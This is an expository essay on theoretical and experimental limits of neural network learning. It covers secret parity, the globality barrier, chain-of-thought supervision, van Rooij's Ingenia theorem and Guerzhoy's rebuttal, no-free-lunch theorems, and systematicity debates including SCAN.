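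The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't get around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ran the experiment, using one hidden layer with ten ReLU units per input bit, more than enough to represent any of the targets. Learning got harder as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The training data contain enough information to learn parity. Each labelled string gives a linear equation about which positions belong to the subset, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, therefore learns parity easily. For 50 bits, about sixty examples nearly always determine the subset, and the calculation takes roughly 125,000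 elementary steps.

The argument requires the subset to be secret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the task is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable LSTM can solve it. To conclude that training fails because the gradient contains almost no information, the argument must also assume some error in the gradient, since an exact gradient would still contain the tiny signal. Kim and Suzuki observe that one well-known version of the proof works only if an adversary chooses the errors.

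### A network built to run another learning algorithm

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a limit on gradient descent whose only errors are random. Each step uses the gradient averaged over all inputs, plus a little Gaussian noise. For large *n*, no polynomial-size network trained this way for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps can learn parities on *n* bits with an accuracy above $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$, whatever its starting weights.

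Abbe and Sandon also proved a seemingly opposite result for stochastic gradient descent that takes a step after each example instead of averaging. This form can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, to nearly the same accuracy. The network still has polynomial size, but its architecture and starting weights are specially designed.

A network can be designed as a kind of computer that runs another learning algorithm, using some of its weights as memory. When an example arrives, the gradient changes those weights as that algorithm would update its memory. For parity, the algorithm could be a form of Gaussian elimination. This works because a single labelled example contains details that an average over many examples loses.

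This construction has little practical value because anyone who can build the network already has the learning algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious reason to run it through gradient descent. They also describe a single network for all tasks that some algorithm can learn within a set time limit. It runs a general procedure that covers every such algorithm, but the obvious one tries programs one by one, and there are about $10^{30}$ programs of just 100 bits.

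The theorem implies that if some efficient algorithm can learn a task, nobody can prove that stochastic gradient descent on neural networks will fail at it without adding a restriction, for example on the architecture, the starting weights or the amount of noise. Most networks in use have standard architectures and start from random weights, so it is more useful to ask what these networks can learn.

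### Sudden success after hidden progress

Such networks do learn secret parities when the subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used strings of *n* = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which only *k* = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. They tried fifteen network designs with three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions and eleven batch sizes, from 1 to 1,024 examples per step. They trained each combination 25 times at each of four step sizes. For every combination, at least a fifth of the attempts at one or more step sizes reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. A simplified transformer also learned the task, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

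In most runs, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose sharply. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training found the right subset by random guessing. Random guessing is as likely to succeed on the first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish early, but in a million runs no network finished much sooner than usual. The finishing time also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

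Their explanation is that the gradient contains a small but usable signal from the start. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. For an input that belongs to the secret subset, the slope of the loss depends on a parity of *k* − 1 bits. For any other input, it depends on a parity of *k* + 1 bits. The unit's on-off behaviour is a majority vote over the inputs, and a majority vote correlates slightly better with parities of fewer bits. Training therefore pushes the relevant weights a little harder than the rest. The difference is roughly

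$$n^{-(k-1)/2}$$

which for *n* = 30 and *k* = 4 is about 1/160. Detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples, or 27,000. If the subset contains half of the bits, the same formula gives a hopelessly small signal, in line with the result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

While the loss barely changed, Barak and colleagues could still see progress in the weights, which kept moving away from their starting values. An experimenter who stopped at that stage would have wrongly concluded that the network could not learn the task. But longer training becomes impractical for large subsets. The number of steps needed grew roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of *k* on small problems, and faster on larger ones. Researchers believe that no algorithm can avoid such growth when the labels are noisy, so gradient descent may be close to the best possible method in that case.

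### What changes when training includes the steps

A different training signal can make the parity of even large subsets learnable. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) splits the parity of a secret subset into a tree. The network first finds the parities of pairs of secret bits, then combines those results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer. During training, the network receives the correct value at every node. The paper proves that a simple recurrent network can then learn the task with a polynomial number of examples and steps.

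They also tested transformers the size of BERT, a 2018 language model, on strings of 8 to 256 bits in which half of the bits mattered. A transformer trained only on final answers had learned nothing about the 32-bit task after more than two million training steps, but it learned the task easily when training included the intermediate values.

The tree helps because it turns one enormous search into many small ones. If the secret subset contains 32 of 64 bits, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets, and getting part of the subset right doesn't improve the score. With the tree, the network has to identify the right pair of earlier values 31 times, choosing from fewer than 4,400 pairs each time. Each correct pair improves the score immediately.

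Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient step if it is given the true intermediate values. They built the parity of two bits into the transformer's feedforward layer, so it only had to learn which positions to attend to. In an experiment, they compared four ways of training such transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with 32 secret positions.

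| Training signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | No better than guessing |
| Correct value for every step, while the network reads its own earlier steps | Steps improved, but the final answer was no better than guessing |
| Correct value for every step, while the network reads the correct earlier steps | Solved |
| Correct value for every step, with a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones are informative | Solved |

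All four networks computed intermediate values before they answered, so room for extra steps was not enough for training to find a solution. Even providing correct targets for the steps did not help as long as mistakes in early steps caused mistakes in later ones.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can represent these parities without written steps. It also proves that learning them this way takes a number of examples exponential in the size of the subset, if the network's memory is limited and training goes through the data only a few times. With written steps, the number of examples grows almost in proportion to the length of the string. In experiments with 100-bit strings, a small transformer without steps failed to learn within ten million examples once four or more bits mattered. With steps, it learned subsets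 of every size tested, from 20 to 100.

Repeating the data weakens the limit. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of six secret positions in 20-bit strings. With a thousand passes through the same 10,000 examples, nearly all of the transformers learned the parity without written steps. Training with written steps took five passes. A four-layer transformer learned from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's theory suggests that this happens because different parities are slightly correlated by chance in a small sample, so the gradient contains more information about the target than it does in a very large sample.

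All these successes depend on someone supplying the correct intermediate steps. For a secret parity, that person must already know the secret. The theorem by Wies and colleagues covers every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, but it also requires someone to supply the steps for each function. This is realistic for arithmetic, where textbooks have worked examples, but not for a problem that nobody has solved.

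A simpler task can sometimes provide the step. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) analyses a transformer trained, in effect, to check whether the first and last symbols of a string match. For two bits, matching is the opposite of XOR, so the trained transformer can work out the parity of a whole string when it is applied repeatedly to its own answers, without any training on parity. Every bit counts in this version of parity, so there is no secret subset to find.

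### The globality barrier

Parity belongs to a group of tasks in which no small part of the input gives a clue to the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, the cycle task. The input is a shuffled list of connections between 2*n* points. The connections form either one ring of 2*n* points or two rings of *n* points each, and the task is to determine whether two given points are in the same ring. Any set of fewer than *n* connections forms the same kinds of fragments in both cases.

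To measure this, Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree. It is the size of the smallest set *S* of input positions for which

$$I(X_S, \hat{P}_X;\, Y) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant *c*. Here *Y* is the answer, $X_S$ is the part of the input at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ records how often each token occurs in the whole input, and *I* measures how much these two reveal about *Y*. In plain terms, the degree is the number of tokens one must look at together to do noticeably better than guessing. It is at least *n* for the cycle task, and *k* for the parity of *k* bits out of *n* (if *k* is at most half of *n*).

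They conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if this number stays constant as inputs get longer. They call the obstacle for all other tasks the globality barrier. They have proved a narrower result, that training fails on one variant of the cycle task, with one ring or three, under technical assumptions that include averaging the gradient over all inputs. In their experiments, the training time for the cycle task grew roughly exponentially with *n*. A transformer with ten million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once *n* reached 7 (only 14 points). Networks with 25 and 85 million weights showed the same kind of growth.

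Abbe and colleagues then let the transformer write in a scratchpad, their term for a chain of thought. They conjectured that the barrier remains if nobody tells the transformer what to write, and proved this for the same variant of the task. If training includes the right steps, such as following the ring from point to point, the globality degree falls to 3 and the transformer learns the task easily.

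But the network may then learn the number of steps along with the method. A transformer trained on rings of 24 points, where every path took 6 steps, failed on paths of 12 steps in rings of the same size. Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an inductive scratchpad, which hides every earlier step except the latest, so that each new step depends only on the question and the current state. The same method also worked on sums and bit strings longer than those in training. Mohsenvand's addition system uses a similar principle.

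The barrier applies to networks that start from random weights. No theorem here shows that a language model already trained on millions of worked solutions cannot learn to write useful steps when rewarded only for correct final answers.

### Shortcuts and varied tasks

Training can also produce a network that scores well without learning the intended solution. Abbe and colleagues gave a transformer a graph with 24 points and 24 random one-way connections, and asked whether one point could be reached from another. After about 2,000 training steps, it was right more than 80% of the time. Further tests suggested that it was judging mostly by how many connections the two points had, rather than by following paths. This often works because a point with many connections is more likely to lie on a path. Researchers call this shortcut learning: the network relies on a feature that usually accompanies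 the right answer, and fails when it doesn't. This shortcut doesn't help in the cycle task, where every point has the same number of connections.

Shah hoped that more varied tasks would lead networks to learn general reasoning instead of shortcuts. A good argument for this is that a network with a hundred tasks may need a hundred shortcuts, whereas one general method could solve them all. For instance, adding rings to the random graphs would penalise a network that only counts connections.

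However, removing a shortcut does not make the general solution easier to reach. The cycle task has no such shortcut, yet the transformers stopped learning it as the rings grew. Secret parity is an even clearer case. The rule is very short, and no partial rule beats guessing, so there is no shortcut to learn instead. But gradient descent still misses the general solution when the subset is large, because it has no slope to follow.

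Variety helps more when training on one task teaches a network part of another. The matching task did this for parity, and in the earlier addition experiments, longer examples of related tasks helped transformers with longer sums. Ordinary text may do the same on a huge scale, because it contains proofs, recipes and homework solutions with their steps written out. Wen and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. When the language model Qwen2-7B processed school maths problems, its attention was concentrated on fewer tokens if the problems came with worked solutions than if they came with bare answers. In their parity experiments, attention had narrowed in the same way when learning succeeded.

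Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, so it cannot show how far Shah's hope holds for large models. But it suggests that the number of tasks matters less than whether some of them are steps towards the others. For example, a thousand unrelated secret parities would make a very varied training set, but learning some of them would not make the rest easier to learn.

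## Has anyone proved that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Failures on tasks such as computing secret parities leave open whether training could produce something like a human mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that, in practice, it cannot. They argue that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle, but the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that it will always be infeasible in practice.

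They named their result the Ingenia theorem after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a person. They allow that this program may run quickly, but the difficulty is in finding it. The theorem is similar in this way to Blum and Rivest's result about training three units, and differs from Sikka and Sikka's argument about how much a finished model can compute.

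### What Dr. Ingenia has to do

Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string from a finite set *B*. For each situation, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a person might show. Dr. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and must find a program *A* of at most *K* bits for which

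$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. The method only has to find such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed *d*.

This is a very low bar. Suppose each situation is described by n = 100 bits, there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and a person might show any of four. Random guessing is then human-like 0.39% of the time. With ε and δ both equal to $1/n^2$, the learned program has to reach 0.40%, and only one training run in 10,000 has to succeed.

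### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* has *n* bits and *y* has one. There is a size limit *k*, and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- Some fast program of at most *k* bits always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
- No program of at most *k* bits, fast or slow, is right with a probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

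With *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, the second statement allows an advantage over coin-tossing of one part in $10^{30}$. The task is to decide which statement is true. This can be hard because data from a good cipher also look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, assuming, as is widely believed, that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, even randomised ones.

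Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call *x* the situation and *y* the behaviour, and set *K* = *k*. With two possible behaviours, chance level is 1/2.
2. Run the learning method on samples of these data. It returns a program of at most *k* bits.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
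4. Repeat many times and keep the best program. If one run in a hundred succeeds, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000.
5. If the best program clearly beats 1/2, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance by a detectable amount. If none exists, no program of that size beats chance by a detectable amount, so none passes the test. This procedure would be fast, which would contradict Hirahara's theorem, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

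### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can at best be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They argue that however much such systems improve, they will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single broad capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would be a fast way to make the whole.

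They regard the theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty. Real engineers use text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what situation. Dr. Ingenia has unbiased, error-free data, a free choice of methods, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and that very low bar to meet. They reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

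The low bar also weakens their conclusion. A random string of a hundred letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so chance level is close to zero, and a chatbot that often replies as a person might is far above it. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this standard and that people think otherwise because the tests are lax. Lax tests might explain why someone mistakes 70% accuracy for 99%, but they can hardly explain why people see frequent success where there is almost none. A better defence is that the theorem concerns growing *n*, so systems could pass at today's lengths and fail at greater ones. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which failure begins, so it cannot support a forecast about the next few decades. A system can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be very accurate. There are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100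 bits, so a program that is right on 99.9% of them is still wrong on about $10^{27}$.

### Bright and dark images

The more basic problem is in step 1 of the proof. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies that method to whatever data the case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. The proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ for both distributions, even though a method that works on one may fail on the other.

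The appendix to the original paper avoids the gap by requiring a method that learns whatever the distribution, provided that some fast program can generate samples from it. The proof then works, but the problem is no longer about people. It is the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, and Guerzhoy notes that its hardness was already well known. Such a method would have to learn the AES cipher, for example. If *M* stands for any fast method, the difference is this:

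$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{proved:} &\quad \text{for every } M \text{ there is some } \mathcal{D} \text{ on which } M \text{ fails} \\
\text{claimed:} &\quad \text{every } M \text{ fails on } \mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with other tasks to show that something must be wrong with the proof. In one example, the situations are greyscale images and the behaviours are the labels "bright" and "dark", depending on whether the average pixel value is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof relies on nothing about human behaviour that isn't also true of this task, so it would also show that no fast method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

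That is plainly false. One method is to compute the average brightness of each training image and put the dividing line halfway between the brightest "dark" image and the darkest "bright" one. After a thousand examples, it will usually misjudge only a fraction of a percent of new images, those that fall in the narrow gap between the two. On data from Perfect-vs-Chance, the same method would compare the average of the bits in *x* with a threshold, and would usually find nothing useful even when a perfect program exists. Its success with images therefore does not provide a way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction the proof needs does not arise. Guerzhoy makes the same argument with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012.

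He compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds. SAT is NP-complete, but some lists are easy, including all those whose conditions involve at most two variables each. For example, the conditions "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or *b*" together force *b* to be true whatever *a* is, and adding "not *b* or *c*" then forces *c* to be true. Following these chains of forced choices quickly settles such lists, even with thousands of variables. The mistake is to call a particular list intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without showing that the list is one of the hard ones.

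The claim about a lower bound fails for the same reason. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring success on every distribution that a fast program can sample. They have not shown that the resulting task is at most as hard as learning from people.

They do think the restriction to distributions that can be sampled quickly is important. Such restrictions can make learning much easier. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved in 2026 that one class of functions takes exponentially many examples to learn if the data can follow any distribution, but only polynomial time if the distribution can be sampled quickly. This doesn't refute the Ingenia theorem, which already includes the restriction. But the restriction is too weak to single out human behaviour. As Guerzhoy points out, it still allows distributions in which people regularly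 produce strings that no real person would write, or answer with the output of a cryptographic hash function.

### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy does not rule out a better proof, but he sees three obstacles. One is that the proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because without one nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning that behaviour. Showing that human behaviour is close to arbitrary would be enough, and he would find that very interesting, but the paper contains no such argument.

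Another approach would be to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps the data include the outputs of every possible algorithm. But people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. Including what they write in the data may make learning much easier, as it did for parity, while leaving it out may make the task unnatural. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that is not an interesting limit on AI. People may also carry out only algorithms similar to ones that already exist as code, which a learner could train on.

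The remaining obstacle to a proof is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, learn from photographs much more easily than a learner with no such preference would. A proof would have to rule out every feasible learner whose bias suits human behaviour the way convolution suits images. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a bias, but says nobody has proved that we won't.

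He acknowledges that his reply does not show that human-like AI is learnable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable. They are right to object to the word "inevitable", but a forecast doesn't need a proof. Engineers trained networks on ImageNet without a theorem showing that it would work.

### The dispute in 2026

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, accepted Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion that June in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, whose main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". Some of van Rooij and Guest's other advice to psychologists, such as not to mistake a model that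 predicts behaviour for an explanation of it, doesn't depend on the theorem.

Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened, or problems that seem hard, such as SAT, have fast algorithms. He thinks physicalists, who hold that everything about the mind is physical, should find the second option easier to believe. He therefore thinks sceptics who simply assume that no such algorithms exist may be begging the question.

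This argument is weaker than his first reply. Evolution had billions of years, and it did not work from samples of human behaviour. It also didn't have to arrive at humans in particular, whereas Dr. Ingenia has a fixed target. At most, the argument suggests that making some kind of language user is not hopelessly improbable, but it doesn't show that anyone can do it by training on data.

### No free lunch

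Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias is related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. People sometimes cite them as proof that general learning is impossible.

A target function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight three-bit strings, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. Suppose a learner has seen that the function gives 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for 100 and 101. It has to predict the values for 110 and 111, and four of the 256 functions agree with the data. A learner that assumes the function copies the first bit predicts 1 for both strings. One that assumes the function gives 1 only for strings beginning with 10 predicts 0 for both.

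| True answers for 110 and 111 | "Copy the first bit" gets right | "Begins with 10" gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other predictions would also average one correct out of two. The same holds for every set of six answers, so averaged over all 256 functions, no learner does better than guessing on unseen strings.

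The average gives every function the same weight, which is equivalent to deciding each of the eight answers by a separate coin toss. The six known answers then contain no information about the other two. With 20-bit strings, a function is a table of about a million answers, and fewer than one such table in $10^{30}$ can be compressed by more than 100 bits. Almost all the functions in the average therefore have essentially no pattern to learn.

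If these theorems ruled out learning by machines, they would also rule out learning by people. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that living things and machines still often learn well. The theorems show that every successful learner depends on an inductive bias that suits its problems. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) says that neural networks succeed because tasks in science and engineering tend to have structure that training can find.

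### Do real data and networks both favour simplicity?

Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. In their view, real data tend to have short programs and networks are biased toward solutions that also have short programs, so the no free lunch theorems may hardly restrict machine learning in practice.

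A short calculation shows how much a preference for simplicity can do. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of at most 100 bits. A program that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs fits 7,700 random examples with a probability of at most $0.99^{7700}$. The chance that any such program fits them all is therefore at most

$$2^{101} \times 0.99^{7700} \approx 0.0006$$

If the true rule can be written as a program of at most 100 bits, a learner that finds any program within that limit that fits 7,700 examples will almost certainly be right at least 99% of the time. This holds however many possible inputs there are.

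How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it, though. In a language with a single symbol for "begins with 10", that rule is as short as "copy the first bit". *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor favours simplicity by some measure, so it is not enough to say that networks do. Their particular bias must also match the data, and it will match only some kinds. People usually defend a bias by pointing to its past successes, but that assumes new problems will resemble old ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) suggests that the match may come partly from people rather than from the world, because people choose the categories, what to measure and how to assemble a dataset. Such a match would still help networks learn human behaviour, where people make both the categories and the data.

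Even a short program can be infeasible to find, though, as with the AES cipher. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from a program of limited size, so by their own account this behaviour is nothing like the noise that dominates the no-free-lunch average. They would have to show that human behaviour is more like a cipher than like the brightness of images.

Children are evidence that at least a large part of human behaviour can be learned from data. They learn a language and countless customs from a limited amount of watching, listening and joining in, so some physical learner has a bias that makes these things learnable. However, evolution supplied that bias, and a child's success doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network has one that is good enough.

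## Can neural networks apply rules to cases unlike their training data?

People often apply a rule to something they have just encountered. Someone who hears that "to dax" is a verb can make sense of "dax twice" without knowing what daxing is. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks don't generalise in this way. They first based this claim on an argument about the mind, and later mostly on experiments.

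### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Connectionism is the view that the mind works like a neural network. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their best-known argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This holds too reliably to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
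3. Symbol systems explain it. If thoughts have parts, as sentences have words, then both thoughts use the same parts and the same structure, and a mind that can form one can form the other.
4. A network without such parts represents each thought as a whole. Whether it can represent both thoughts depends on its wiring and training, and one could easily build a network that has only one of them.
5. A network that does have such parts, and processes them according to their structure, is just one way of building a symbol system.

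They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, even if its neurons form a network.

The argument doesn't rule out a network that behaves systematically, since Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbol-processing machines. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it by implementing symbols, and so offers no alternative to them. An engineer who only wants a systematic machine can accept the second outcome. But the argument also suggests a limit on learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw network learning as statistical association, in which a network comes to infer "A" from "A and B" because training paired them. That would not teach the network to infer "C" from "C and D".

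They also argued that networks can't understand endlessly many sentences, as people in principle can. Doing so takes a memory that can grow while the machine stays the same, and networks, they wrote, "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", because adding units changes the connections. This is true if the units are the only memory and each holds a fixed number of bits. It doesn't apply to Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which stores more by using longer fractions, or to a language model that keeps its intermediate results in text.

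David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that human thought has this unlimited reach, since few people can follow a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such failures come from limited memory and attention, not from a lack of knowledge, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Defenders of language models can use the same reply, as a later dispute about puzzles shows.

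The main connectionist answer was to deny the fourth premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that several researchers had already given networks structured representations. Paul Smolensky's method is a clear example. It represents each person and each role by a list of numbers, multiplies each person by their role, and adds up the results. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover (1, 0) and the loved one (0, 1). Then

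$$
\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Four units can hold these four numbers. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for the lover's role gives back (1, 2), the vector for John. If the two people swap roles, the same four units represent "Mary loves John", and the same multiplication gives the vector for Mary.

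Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that this shows only that a network can be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds have to be. But a symbol system doesn't have to be systematic either, since one could write a grammar in which "John" can only be the subject. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed answers and notes that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. The dispute over explanation stayed open, but experiments could test whether training makes networks behave systematically.

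### Copying a digit that was always 0

In 1998 Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he tested them on odd numbers, the networks still wrote a 0 at the end. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) recounts that people given the same examples usually copy the odd numbers without trouble.

A network trained to copy even binary numbers fails on odd ones because of how backpropagation changes its weights. The change to a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. In a network with five input units connected to five output units, the fifth input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving it never change. The correct fifth output is also always 0, so training adjusts that unit's other weights until it outputs 0 whatever the input. Given 11111, the network outputs something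 close to 11110. Training on more even numbers or adding hidden layers would not help, because the weights leaving the fifth input would still never change.

The training data don't determine which rule is correct. "Copy all five digits" and "copy the first four digits and write 0" fit the even binary numbers equally well, just as addition and Kripke's quaddition both fit small sums. People prefer the first rule partly because they can see that the fifth digit of the input corresponds to the fifth digit of the output. An ordinary network doesn't have this information, so scrambling the order of its output units wouldn't affect how well it learns, though it would make the task much harder for a person.

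Other designs do have the right bias. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) compares several ways of learning this task from the even numbers up to 30. One design uses the same weights at every position, so in its simplest form each output is $y_i = w\,x_i$. Training on the first four digits sets *w* to 1, and the network then copies the fifth correctly. Another design converts the digits into one number and fits a straight line, which works for numbers of any size. So Marcus identified a real limit of one kind of network under one training method, and a small change to the architecture removes it.

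### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested the recurrent networks that then dominated machine translation on a toy language called SCAN. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each of which corresponds to one sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained 180 network configurations five times each and tested them on commands that were not in the training data.

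| Commands in the test | Best network for that test | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

On the random test, the best overall network got about 93% of the new commands right after training on only 4% of the commands. On longer commands, the networks failed partly because they ended their output too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, which would still be poor for a person who knew what every word meant.

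The networks did better with "turn left" than with "jump" because the action for "turn left", LTURN, was also part of other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the single-word command. The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" wasn't close to that of any other command. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

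Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network has little basis for treating "jump" like "walk" if "jump" appears only on its own in the training data, so they added some combinations with "jump". With 8 of these the network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it improved gradually as examples were added, whereas someone who has worked out the rule for "twice" needs no examples of "jump twice".

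*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles word order and word meaning separately and does much better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on the original scores, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were still unsystematic. This is evidence against the idea that networks in general can't learn such rules. It also suggests that in 2017 a standard architecture with ordinary training usually didn't learn them.

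### Practising on many small languages

In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many different tasks with similar rules, so that it would learn how to pick up rules. They published such a system in *Nature* in 2023. It was a standard transformer, with no special parts for handling symbols.

Each training episode used a new miniature language of made-up words, whose meanings were coloured circles or ways of arranging them. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. The network received a few translated examples and new phrases to translate. Because the meanings changed from episode to episode, it could not rely on memorised words and had to work out the rules from the examples. After about 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network a new language. It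 translated 82.4% of the new phrases correctly, compared with 80.7% for 25 people who saw the same examples, and its mistakes resembled theirs.

The resemblance in mistakes is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put typical human mistakes into the training data. The training languages also came from the same template as the test language, so training covered exactly the kind of generalisation that the test required. A version of the method made very few errors on SCAN's "jump" test but failed completely on longer commands. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the method does not automatically extend to kinds of generalisation not covered in training.

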